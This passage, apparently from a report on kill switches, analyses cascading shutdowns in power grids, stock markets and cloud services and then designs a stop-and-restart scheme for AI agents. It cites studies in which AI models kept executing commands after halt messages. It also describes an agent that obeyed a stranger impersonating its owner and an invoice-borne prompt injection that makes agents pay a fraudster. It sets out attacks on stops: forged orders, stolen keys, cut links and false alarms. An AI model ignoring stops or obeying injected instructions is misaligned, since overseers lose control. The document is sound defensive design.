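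Huizenga's text also falls between fail-open and fail-closed. When a check can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, the secretary could require a report to the Commerce Department, after allowing a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The chip would keep running in the meantime. An attacker who blocked the signal could therefore cause paperwork and perhaps an inspection, but not an outage. Smugglers could also block the signal and keep using the chip, but the authorities would know from the missing signal which chip to look for.

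## How one shutdown causes others

Shutting down one system can cause a chain of unintended shutdowns, called a cascade. A cascade can start in three ways. The stopped system's work may move to the systems still running and overload them. Many systems may have the same protective threshold, so one disturbance shuts them all down. Or many systems may depend on one service and fail when it does.

A shared threshold or service produces a common-cause failure, which may go no further. It becomes a cascade if the systems that shut down make conditions worse for those still running.

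### When the work moves elsewhere

Suppose n AI providers have equal capacity and each uses a fraction u of it. If one provider's capacity counts as 1, their customers need n × u in total. After k providers stop, n − k of capacity remains. The survivors can take on all the work only if n × u is at most n − k, which means

u ≤ (n − k)/n.

If one of three equal-sized providers shuts down, the other two can take on its load only if all three were running at no more than two thirds of capacity. If they were running at 75%, the remaining two would each need to run at 112.5%, which is impossible. If they were running at 60%, the remaining two would each run at 90%, which is within capacity.

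| Number of providers | Highest safe utilisation if one stops | Highest safe utilisation if two stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

An industry of many small providers can run closer to full capacity than an industry of a few large ones and still survive the loss of one provider. When providers differ in size, the largest determines how much spare capacity the industry needs. If one company has half the industry's capacity, every provider has to run at 50% of its capacity or less for the industry to survive that company shutting down.

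The formula assumes that every customer switches to another provider and that they spread out evenly. Some customers would probably wait instead, which would reduce the load on the remaining providers. If three providers run at 75% utilisation and one stops, the other two can cope as long as no more than two thirds of its work moves to them. Uneven switching makes overload more likely. If the three providers run at 60% and all the displaced customers choose the same substitute, it faces 120% of its capacity while the third provider still has 40% of its capacity free.

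Software that repeats failed requests makes an overload worse. A provider receiving 112.5% of the requests it can handle has to turn away one in nine. If each customer's program tries up to four times before giving up, a request is lost only when all four attempts fail. For one request in nine to be lost, each attempt must fail about 58% of the time. Counting repeated attempts, the provider now receives 237% of the requests it can handle. If turning requests away also takes some computing, the provider can serve even fewer.

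Google Cloud describes an overload of this kind in us-west1, one of its American regions. After a network fault, automatic rerouting failed to spread traffic properly over the remaining links, and the traffic exceeded their capacity. The congestion slowed the databases that other services rely on, and storage and login services then began to time out.

### Data centres that left the grid together

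At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage power line in Virginia. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes what followed in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried several times to reconnect it from each end. This is normal because most such faults clear by themselves, but this one persisted, and the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

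Data centres have batteries to cover such dips. Many also count the dips, and typically, after three within a minute, the data centre switches to its own backup supply and stays there until staff reconnect it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres, and the power company had not disconnected any of them.

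The rule makes sense for one data centre, since three dips in a minute may well mean that worse is coming. But grid operators had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of so many customers. Losing that many customers at once raises both the frequency and the voltage. In 2024 the rise was harmless, and operators returned the voltage to normal by switching off some equipment.

Two years later, on 22 July 2026, another line in northern Virginia failed, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. According to PJM, which operates the grid there, this drop in demand raised the voltage enough to make a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, disconnect too. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or almost 4%, in the largest such event it has had. Its operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes.

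Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 megawatts in the second. A cascade dies out if this ratio stays below one, as it did here. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the protective equipment on the line had worked normally and that the data centres were disconnecting too early. No binding American standard yet requires them to stay connected. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first rules for such customers by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the requirements for staying connected during a dip until 2027.

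### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a cascading shutdown blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours.

Power stations disconnect themselves when the voltage gets dangerously high. But while connected, many of them help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, each station that disconnected to protect itself therefore raised the voltage for the others. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence of disconnections. At 12:32:57 a fault trip near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, followed almost immediately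 by 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21 the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

Some of these were false stops. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's report, some power stations had set their voltage limits lower than the rules allowed. Others disconnected without the short delay that would have let a spike pass. Even correct settings left hardly any margin, because Spain let its main grid reach 435 kilovolts at times and some stations only had to stay connected up to 435.

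Wrong settings were only part of the cause, and the panel declined to blame any one factor. Its simulations suggest that more equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain had such equipment standing idle, but staff had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. Operators had also just calmed a series of swings in the grid with measures that raised the voltage, which brought the system closer to a cascade.

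Both countries had an automatic defence, load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the supply for the rest. It worked as designed but did not help, because it was meant for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers does not lower an excessive voltage and may even raise it, as the loss of demand did in Virginia.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

People, unlike machines, can react to a threshold before it is reached. On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, an automatic trading halt, for its whole stock market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

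*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports when the index hit each limit. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, it reached the 5% limit at 1:12 pm. After trading resumed, it fell to the 7% limit in less than seven minutes. On Thursday it hit the first limit at 9:42 am and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading had resumed. That evening the regulator suspended the breaker, which had been in force for four trading days.

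Many people blamed what economists call the magnet effect. An investor who had planned to sell gradually over the afternoon sees a halt coming and sells everything immediately, for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt.

The evidence for such a rush is fairly good. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations of trading in individual Chinese shares during the two crashes. Prices tended to fall further as the market neared a limit, and this pull was stronger towards the 7% limit, which would end trading for the day. In a mathematical model by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), described in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, prices become more volatile as the limit approaches, which makes a halt more likely. Their data were consistent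 with this. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers* adds that the market-wide halt interacted with China's older price limits on single shares, so one safety threshold strengthened the pull of another.

Jian and colleagues found a narrower effect. Near the limit, sudden jumps became more likely, but ordinary price falls did not, and general volatility did not rise. More people also wanted to trade at once, while the supply of willing counterparties stayed the same. In an earlier period without a breaker, the index also fell far enough to have triggered one, but being close to that level did not change the chance of a jump. This comparison separates the effect of the breaker from the effect of a falling market.

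Evidence from America suggests the opposite. Trading halted four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. Exchanges have an interest in that result, since they run the breakers. But American investors had also lived with breakers for decades, whereas China's breaker halted trading on its first day in use.

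A spokesman for China's regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together. That seems right, because after the first halt the market was only two percentage points from a shutdown for the day, and everyone had 15 minutes to consider that risk.

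### Google's red button

On 12 June 2025, the failure of a single program, Service Control, disrupted Google Cloud customers around the world. Service Control checks that each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a customer whose online checkout was failing, reproduces Google's full incident report.

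In late May, Google engineers added a new quota check to Service Control. They released it region by region, but the new code never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. The check had a "red-button", a kill switch for that one feature. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, someone entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

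Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The red button took about 25 minutes to get ready and had reached every region by minute 40. It worked, and the smaller regions began to recover. But in some of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to two hours and 40 minutes, so the restart accounted for more of its outage than the original bug did.

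A surge can last a long time because servers retry requests that time out. Suppose 10,000 servers each need one response from a database that can handle 100 requests a second. If the requests are spread out evenly, all the servers are running after 100 seconds. But if the servers all send their requests at once, and each retries after five seconds without a response, the database answers only 500 in time. It then spends the next 95 seconds on the other 9,500 original requests, which have already timed out. The retries wait in the queue and time out too, so in the worst case the restart never finishes.

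The standard fix is randomised exponential backoff, in which each server waits a random time before retrying and doubles the maximum wait after every failure. Google admitted that Service Control lacked it. Engineers had to manually limit how many copies of the service started at a time and send some reads to other databases.

The outage also disabled some of the tools used to detect and report it. Google posted its first notice about an hour late because its status page depended on the failed systems. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud, so it failed too. According to SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025), the disruption reached parts of Cloudflare, which many other services depend on.

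Google plans to make Service Control fail open, letting requests through when one of its checks breaks. This is sensible for quotas, since at worst some customers use more than their share for an hour, but it would be dangerous for authorisation, because an attacker who could crash the check could get in without permission.

### Cascades among AI services

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a kill switch on one AI model or provider caused others to shut down. The closest case is Cloudflare's outage of December 2025, when a kill switch disrupted websites that used Cloudflare, but the damage spread no further and the target was not an AI system. The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models came too soon after their release to show whether customers switching to other providers would overload them.

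AI services have failed because something they shared failed. Many AI applications search for information in databases run by Pinecone, which lost several services during the Google Cloud outage. Pinecone's *Google Cloud outage impacting all GCP clusters* (2025) lists inference and its AI assistant among them. The company declared the incident over after eight hours.

In the guardrail tests by Zhou and colleagues, a delay spread from one poisoned agent to three healthy ones, but a test with four agents doesn't show how thousands would behave.

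The rest is conjecture, though some of it is well reasoned. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 80% of the market, so a flaw at one could quickly reach every application built on its models. It adds that most application developers reduce this risk by keeping a "hot backup", a second provider ready to take over at once.

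Hot backups protect each developer, but they also shift load to other providers when one stops. If the three companies are of equal size, each has about 27% of the market. If one stopped and all its customers switched, the rest of the industry could absorb them only if it had been running below about 73% of capacity. It is hard to know from outside whether providers have that much room, since they don't usually publish their utilisation. Without backups, more applications would stop working, but the other providers would be unaffected.

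The customers might not spread out evenly either. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) advises banks to choose as a fallback the next-highest-scoring model from a different provider, provided the loss of quality is acceptable. This is good advice for one bank, but if every bank follows it with the same rankings, they will all pick the same fallback, which will have to carry all the displaced load.

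Shutdowns could also spread through monitoring. A company may run its agents on one provider's model and monitor them with a second provider's model, with a rule that the agents stop if the monitor does. Suspending the second model would then halt agents that run on the first. The rule is sound, because unmonitored agents are dangerous, but it means a suspension can affect customers who may be unknown to whoever ordered it.

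Shutdowns may also spread between agents that belong to different companies. The insurance paper puts this in a separate category and gives the example of one bank's agent dealing with another's. Suppose a purchasing agent is waiting for a supplier's agent that somebody has just switched off. If the purchasing agent's monitor treats a long silence as a fault and stops the agent, the next agent in line will start waiting as well. Also, if an AI provider announced the alarm level at which it would suspend a model, customers might leave as alarms approached that level, much as Chinese investors apparently did. They might then overload other providers before the model was suspended.

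Shutting down AI chips could also affect the power grid. The Virginia data centres kept their computers running on backup power, but the grid lost the same demand as if the computers had stopped. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, an illustrative figure, a switch that stopped 100,000 chips would remove 140 megawatts of demand, which a large grid should handle easily. Stopping 2.7 million chips in one area would match the demand lost in the July 2026 event. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan for governments that act only after AI has done substantial harm, and it may involve shutting chips off completely. Authorities carrying out that plan would want to warn grid operators first or turn the chips off over several minutes. A data centre that still controlled its chips could end the dangerous program at once, then run harmless calculations while it gradually reduced its power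 use.

### The smallest stop that spreads

An attacker may be able to cause a large outage by capturing a small switch whose effects spread.

Suppose a large provider has a capacity of 100 and a load of 60, a medium one has a capacity of 50 and a load of 45, and a small one has a capacity of 30 and a load of 20. Their combined capacity of 180 exceeds their combined load of 125, but the small provider's customers all use the medium one as their backup. If an attacker stops the small provider, which carries 16% of the total load, the medium one faces a load of 65 and fails. Its load then moves to the large provider, which faces 125 and fails too, so all the work stops.

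Timing helps an attacker as much as the choice of target. When three equal providers run at 75% of capacity, an attacker has to disable at least three quarters of one provider to overload the industry. At a busy hour, when they run at 90%, disabling 30% of one provider is enough.

When many systems share a shutdown threshold, an attacker may not need to stop any of them directly. In Virginia, three short voltage dips had the same effect as a stop command sent to dozens of data centres. Researchers have also simulated an attack in which hacked smart meters switch customers' power on and off rhythmically, making the grid swing. *A Load-Oscillating Attack from Compromised Smart Meters Could Cause a Blackout* quotes one of the researchers, Cotilla-Sanchez, who says that less than 2% of the grid's load is needed to make it unstable. This result comes from a simulator, and nobody has tried the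 attack on a working grid. He suggests that operators who detect the rhythm could disconnect the affected area, sacrificing it to save the rest of the grid.

To find the right target, an attacker needs information that outsiders rarely have, such as how busy each provider is, which providers back up others and where the thresholds lie. Even insiders find cascades hard to predict. The expert investigation of the Iberian blackout took almost a year, even with the operators' data. An attacker could learn by causing small disturbances and watching the response, but each attempt risks discovery.

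Defenders can run the same search with better data. For 20 connected services, they would need to simulate only 20 single shutdowns and 190 pairs. But the services usually belong to competitors, who would have to tell one another how close their services are to their limits.

### Random delays

*Delay Makes a Difference* (2013) proposes that each smart meter wait a random time before acting on a command, as a defence against mass disconnection. In simulated attacks, the delay prevented rapid changes in the grid's total load and gave the electricity company time to notice and intervene. The paper recommends a geometric delay, which greatly reduced the size of an attack and had little effect on the company's daily work.

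A geometric delay works like a repeated lottery. In every interval, a waiting meter disconnects with some fixed probability p, and otherwise waits for the next draw. The share of meters that have disconnected after t intervals is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

Suppose a million homes use one kilowatt each and p is 1/60 a minute, so that the average wait is an hour. Without the delay, a false command removes 1,000 megawatts of demand at once, about two thirds of what the Virginia data centres removed in 2024. With the delay, it removes about 17 megawatts in the first minute. If the company cancels the command after 10 minutes, about 15% of the homes have lost power, and after 30 minutes about 40% have. A household that is due for disconnection keeps its supply for an extra hour on average, which hardly matters.

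The delay should also frustrate an attacker who wants to switch homes on and off in a rhythm, because the meters no longer switch at the same time. It helps less if the attacker has replaced the meters' keys, because the company could then see the attack but not cancel it.

In most emergencies, an AI company can't wait an hour for a shutdown to take effect. It could stop a single agent or account immediately and delay only commands that stop thousands of customers. Even then, it may be able to delay those commands by only seconds, which would spread out the shock to other systems but give staff no time to cancel a forged command. Random delays suit restarts much better, since few emergencies require every customer to come back in the same minute.

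### What containment costs

Spare capacity is the simplest protection against shifted load. Three providers running at 75% of capacity would each need 12.5% more capacity to survive the loss of one of them, and 2.25 times their current capacity to survive the loss of two. A provider could use the extra machines for work that can wait, such as training new models, and interrupt it when a competitor's customers arrive. It would then lose some training time, and would need a reason to accept that loss for the benefit of a competitor's customers.

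Spare capacity also shortens the recovery. If a service stops for two hours and all the work that arrives in that time waits, the service has to clear the backlog with whatever capacity it isn't using for new requests. This takes three hours at 60% utilisation, six at 75% and eighteen at 90%.

Staggered thresholds cost almost nothing to install, and the timings NERC published suggest they would have helped in Virginia. Suppose that, of the data centres that disconnected at the third dip, a third had been set to disconnect after three dips within a minute, a third after four and a third after five. The first group would have disconnected when it did, the second about five seconds later, and the last not at all, because at most four of the six dips fell within any one minute. The loss at the third dip would have been about 420 megawatts instead of 1,260.

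Owners who accept a later threshold, however, put expensive equipment at greater risk so that everyone else has a steadier grid. They have little reason to volunteer, so such settings usually need a rule, and the Iberian investigators found that some owners had not followed existing rules. Staggering also makes some systems stop later than they should in a real emergency.

Load shedding keeps an overloaded provider running by refusing some work. In the example of the three unequal providers, the medium one could have refused 15 of its 65 units and carried on with 50. Customers would have lost 12% of the total work instead of all of it. The provider has to decide in advance whose requests to refuse, and if it puts hospitals first, other customers have a reason to pose as hospitals. Refusing a request also has to take little time and computing power, and customers' programs have to wait before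 retrying, or the repeated requests will overload the provider again.

A shedding scheme can make a failure worse if it cuts off something needed to fix it. Power Magazine reports that existing schemes often disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the homes beneath them, which removes supply the grid needs. An AI provider that shed its least profitable customers first might likewise cut off small security firms whose tools were helping to find the cause.

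Staged restarts prevent the surge that prolonged Google's outage. NERC advises grid operators to agree in advance with large customers how fast they may reconnect. The Iberian panel wants similar rules for solar power, because reconnecting it too early can collapse a partly restored grid. In Spain, several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and operators had to supply those regions from neighbouring areas.

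Restarting in stages takes longer. If an AI company lets its customers back in ten groups, five minutes apart, the last group waits 45 minutes longer than the first. After a false stop, that delay adds to the damage. An attacker who can trigger the switch therefore causes a longer outage at a company that restarts in stages than at one that risks letting everyone back at once and succeeds. But the company that restarts in stages knows roughly when its service will be back.

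## Designing and testing a safer kill switch for an AI service

Suppose an AI company hosts one model for two customers. A hospital's agents read patient records and send drug orders to the pharmacy, while a retailer's agents pay suppliers and refund shoppers. The company wants to be able to stop any of these agents within seconds without giving an intruder an easy way to disrupt the hospital. (All figures for this service are illustrative.)

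The defences against forgery, theft, false alarms and lost signals partly conflict. The designer should first decide what a stop does to an agent's unfinished work, because the way to settle those conflicts depends on it.

### The stopped state

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2. According to Schneider Electric, a category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop cuts it only after the motors have brought the machine to a halt. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, according to Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*. wenglor's *Stop Category* says category 2 is not allowed when there is danger, so an emergency stop under ISO 13850 must be category 0 or 1.

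An agent's access to other systems is its nearest equivalent of motor power. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a model's output does nothing until a program with the right passwords carries it out. Taking away the passwords therefore stops the agent, whatever the model produces.

| Category | Machine | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once and coasts | Loses its access at once, leaving work half done |
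| 1 | Brakes under power, then loses power | Starts nothing new, completes or hands over its current action, then loses its access |
| 2 | Brakes and keeps its power | Pauses and keeps its access |

This design uses category 1 for most stops, with a limit of ten seconds before category 0 takes over. Category 2 suits a routine pause, such as waiting for a manager's approval, but not an agent that an attacker may control.

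The retailer's agent pays a supplier in three steps. It reserves the money, tells the bank to send it and records the payment in the accounts. If a category 0 stop comes between the second and third steps, the supplier has the money but the accounts still show an unpaid bill, and the next agent to see the bill may pay it again. Even an error message from the bank wouldn't show that the payment had failed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error alone doesn't prove that a remote action had no effect. A person or program has to ask the bank about that payment by its reference number.

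If the payment was wrong, the company can try to reverse it with a second transaction, which engineers call a compensating action. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) lists three ways this falls short of a true undo. Other systems can see the payment and act on it before the reversal. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. Finally, the reversal only restores something equivalent to the original state, and it may go wrong.

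The stopped agent should not reverse its own actions. It may be under an attacker's control, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model asked to find the right compensating action may hallucinate. A small conventional program can instead run a reversal that the developer wrote in advance for each type of action. Such preparation seems rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

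A safe stopped state is hard to define for a drug order. Suppose the kill switch stops an agent after it has ordered a blood thinner but before the pharmacy confirms the order. Cancelling the order automatically could leave the patient without the drug. Leaving it in place could lead to a double dose if a nurse sees no confirmation and orders again by hand. The safest option is probably to put the order on hold, with a warning on the patient's record and an alert to a pharmacist who can find out what the patient has been given.

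The pharmacist needs a short message rather than a log. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, propose that the message state what the agent completed, what the system undid, what is pending and what nobody can undo. In their example, an agent has paid a deposit on a flat when a security monitor correctly stops it because the letting agency is demanding the user's biometric ID. The user's data is safe, but the user has lost the deposit and the flat. Bhatia and Neuman would have the system ask the user before a stop causes such a loss. This works if the system can hold the agent's action in the meantime and the user is awake to answer.

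The retailer can switch the remaining work to a fallback model. The fallback should receive the list of pending tasks but not the stopped agent's conversation, since text that hijacked the first model might hijack the second. The hospital hands its work over to people, so it needs order forms and enough staff who have recently practised doing the work themselves.

Automatic reversals also make a false stop more harmful, because an intruder who stops thousands of healthy agents could reverse thousands of valid payments too. In this design, the reversal program runs without approval only when a stop covers a single session. For wider stops, it prepares a list of proposed reversals for a person to approve.

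### Stop buttons on current products

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software kit that connects a model to its tools. Many frameworks include controls for pausing, rejecting, cancelling or timing out an agent's actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and found that none of the six reliably prevented further actions.

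Five of the six frameworks can ask a person for approval before an action. In each, the request paused only one branch of the agent's work, so an action in a parallel branch could go ahead before the person clicked "reject". CrewAI, the sixth, asks for a person's view only after the action. In all six, some actions also took effect after the software had reported a cancellation.

Khan then ran four AI models through LangGraph on three tasks likely to expose the fault. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, from none of DeepSeek's 300 to 133 of GPT-4o's. The fault should be rarer in ordinary use, because models mostly acted one step at a time on a standard set of retail and airline tasks, although GPT-4o still sent two consequential actions together in 9 of 52 cases. A buyer shouldn't rely on models acting one step at a time, since 45 of the 115 retail tasks need at least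 two consequential actions.

Khan's remedy is a gate, a small separate program that every action has to pass through. With the gate, no action went ahead during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and the gate added about a millisecond to each action. Khan both wrote and tested the gate, so an independent replication would be useful, and the published code should make one easy. The gate can stop only the actions that pass through it, so a single tool with its own route to the bank would defeat it.

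Asking a model to stop is less reliable than having a separate program end its run. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent a halt message to agents that were checking a server's health. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, kept going in all 40 runs and carried out about 2.5 more commands on average. They always acknowledged the message when it came as part of the conversation, but never mentioned it when it came in the output of a command. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. A program outside the model that ended the agent's run when it detected the message worked in all 120 attempts, across six models.

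These models are old, and newer ones may well be more obedient. But an obedient model may also follow a stranger's orders. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A switch outside the model avoids both problems because it works without the agent's cooperation and doesn't rely on the agent to check who is giving the order.

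The hospital and retailer design therefore puts the switch in a gate outside both the model and the framework. That makes the gate a single point of failure, so the company needs spare gates. Each customer can also stop agents by cancelling the accounts the agents use in the customer's own systems.

### A ladder of stops

The gate accepts stops of five sizes, and wider stops need more approval. The last column of the table applies a rearranged form of the earlier rule for government orders, which requires the chance that the danger is real to be above C/(C + H). Here H, the damage a stop would prevent, is $100,000.

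| Scope | Who can order it | Cost of a false stop (C) | Chance of real danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The automatic monitor, the customer or one engineer | $10 | 0.01% |
| One agent, in all its sessions | The customer or one engineer | $1,000 | 1% |
| One customer | The customer or any two engineers | $20,000 | 17% |
| The model | Two of three shift leaders | $1 million | 91% |
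| The whole service | Two of three shift leaders and one of two managers on call | $5 million | 98% |

An alarm with a one-in-fifty chance of being right justifies stopping an agent but not cutting off a customer. Narrow stops should be quick because a mistaken one does little harm, and because catching the problem early may make a wider stop unnecessary.

Stopping an agent also has to stop any sub-agents to which it has passed work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which the sub-agents' credentials derive from the agent's own, so a single revocation cancels them all without the need to find each sub-agent.

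Approvers for the wider stops are mostly people on shift, because people at home answer too slowly. If each of the three shift leaders responds within two minutes 95% of the time, there is a 0.7% chance that fewer than two respond in time. Also requiring approval from one of two managers, who each respond 80% of the time, raises the chance of missing an approval to nearly 5%.

The ladder is too slow if staff have to take every step in order. Suppose an engineer starts by stopping one session and spends four minutes at each step checking whether the stop was wide enough. The engineer orders the whole service stopped after 16 minutes, by which time an agent whose copies double every two minutes has 256 copies. Staff must therefore be able to start at any step. The calculation also changes when many agents share a flaw. If $100 million is at risk, a 5% chance of real danger is enough to justify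 stopping the whole service.

Even two minutes may be too long, so one engineer can put the whole service on hold for 15 minutes. During a hold, agents can still read and answer questions, but the gate blocks payments, new agents and any drug order a pharmacist hasn't signed. The approvers use that time to decide whether to order a full stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly recommends narrowing an agent's powers where ending them would cause significant loss.

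### Who may restart it

Restarting takes a separate decision, as it does on a factory floor. Restart officers have keys that can restart a customer's agents, the model or the whole service but can't stop anything. Engineers' keys can't restart any of these, so neither a thief with an engineer's key nor an engineer under pressure from an angry customer can switch a dangerous model back on. The customer alone can restart a single session, while restarting a single agent takes the customer and one engineer together.

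Before restarting more of the service, the officers check that someone has found the cause, that the agents have new passwords, and that staff have settled every pending payment and drug order. They also check that agents won't repeat finished work. Khan found that LangGraph agents repeated a completed action when they resumed after an approval pause, while agents on Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks did not.

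These checks prolong every false stop, which helps an intruder. The design keeps the stop in force and calls in a second pair of officers after an hour. If the stop instead expired by itself after, say, two hours, an attacker who locked the officers out of their accounts could bring a dangerous model back just by waiting. The design accepts longer false stops to prevent this, but a company whose agents only wrote advertisements might reasonably choose a stop that expires.

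Published rules offer little guidance on restarting a stopped AI system. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains when it may run again. The staged return of the two Claude models in June 2026 is one of the few precedents, and Anthropic and the government had to devise the process as they went. According to *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September, would have the US standards agency NIST write standards for controlling agents. Those standards could usefully cover restarts.

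### Five events

At 2:10 am, a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the retailer's agents pay a fraudster every five seconds. The monitor stops one session after another, but new sessions open the same invoice. At 2:13 an engineer stops all the agents. By then 36 payments have gone out, and the bank may not recover them all. A limit of ten payments an hour to any new account would have reduced the loss. Stopping the agents also leaves honest suppliers unpaid until morning, and it can't stop any program the agents have started on somebody else's computer.

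In the next event, the company receives a forged letter, seemingly from the Department of Homeland Security, ordering it to switch the model off. The gate would reject a forged command, but the letter could trick the shift leaders, whose commands the gate accepts. They therefore telephone the department on a number agreed in advance, and put the service on hold if the letter describes an immediate danger. A forger can still cause a 15-minute hold, and a genuine order has to wait until somebody answers the phone. The check also has to be quick, since Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down in June 2026, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

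A thief who steals one engineer's key can't stop the model, but can stop the hospital's drug-ordering agent. If the hospital and another engineer restart the agent, the thief can stop it again. To limit this, the gate accepts only two stops of the same agent and one hold from any one key in a day. The hospital still has to order drugs by hand for a while, probably at a time the thief chooses. The company also has to cancel the stolen key, which leaves one fewer engineer with a working key until a replacement is ready.

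The false alarm begins when a planted web page makes 5,000 of the retailer's healthy sessions look dangerous, and the monitor stops them all. Each command stays within its scope, but together they have nearly the same effect as stopping all of the retailer's sessions. An engineer who spots the page can tell the monitor to ignore it, but this may take ten minutes. Meanwhile, the reversal program handles the event as 5,000 separate small stops and starts to reverse good payments. It needs its own limit, such as 50 reversals an hour. Even then, up to 50 suppliers or shoppers lose money they were owed, and the engineer has had no time for any other alarm.

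In the last event, the company's consoles lose contact with the gate while the model continues to run. After the retailer's five-minute grace period, the gate holds all payments, so an attacker who cut the connection to cause an outage has succeeded there. The hospital's agents continue to draft drug orders, but a pharmacist has to approve each one. An attacker who cut the connection to keep hijacked agents running at the hospital can still use them to read patient records until hospital staff cancel the agents' accounts. The staff can do this without the company's network, but only if someone telephones to tell them about the problem.

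### Drills and measures

Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". A company can measure whether its policies work.

| Measure | How to take it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the first alarm to the last action that reaches another system | 30 seconds for a session, 5 minutes for the model |
| False stops | Count them at each scope, along with monitors that staff have switched off | No more than one false stop of a customer a year |
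| Largest scope per command | On a test copy, stop as much as possible with one key | One agent, or one 15-minute hold |
| Time to restore | From the stop to the last settled payment or drug order | 1 hour for an agent, 8 hours for the model |

Both time measures depend on the chosen end point. Khan's results show that a console can display "cancelled" before the last action takes effect. Service may also return hours before the hospital has sorted out its pending drug orders.

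When the timing starts also matters, because people may not press the button at all. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that a company should measure how long people take to decide to stop a service as carefully as it measures how long the stop command takes.

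A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If a stop works n times in a row, the company can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n of the time. By this rule, Munirathinam's 120 successes put the failure rate below 2.5%. A year of successful weekly drills would put it below about 6%, and getting it below 1% would take 300 successful drills. Narrow stops happen so often that ordinary records will soon provide enough data. For stops of the whole model, the company needs a test copy with thousands of simulated agents in the middle of payments and orders, and at least one drill a year on the real service at a quiet hour. The test copy can't show whether hospital staff will cope, and the real drill will cause some disruption.

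The drills should include the conditions under which the design is weakest. One could run at 3 am with the login service down and a shift leader missing. In another, the night team could receive a forged letter without warning. In a third, the agents should take several actions at once, since the controls Khan tested failed mainly when actions ran in parallel.

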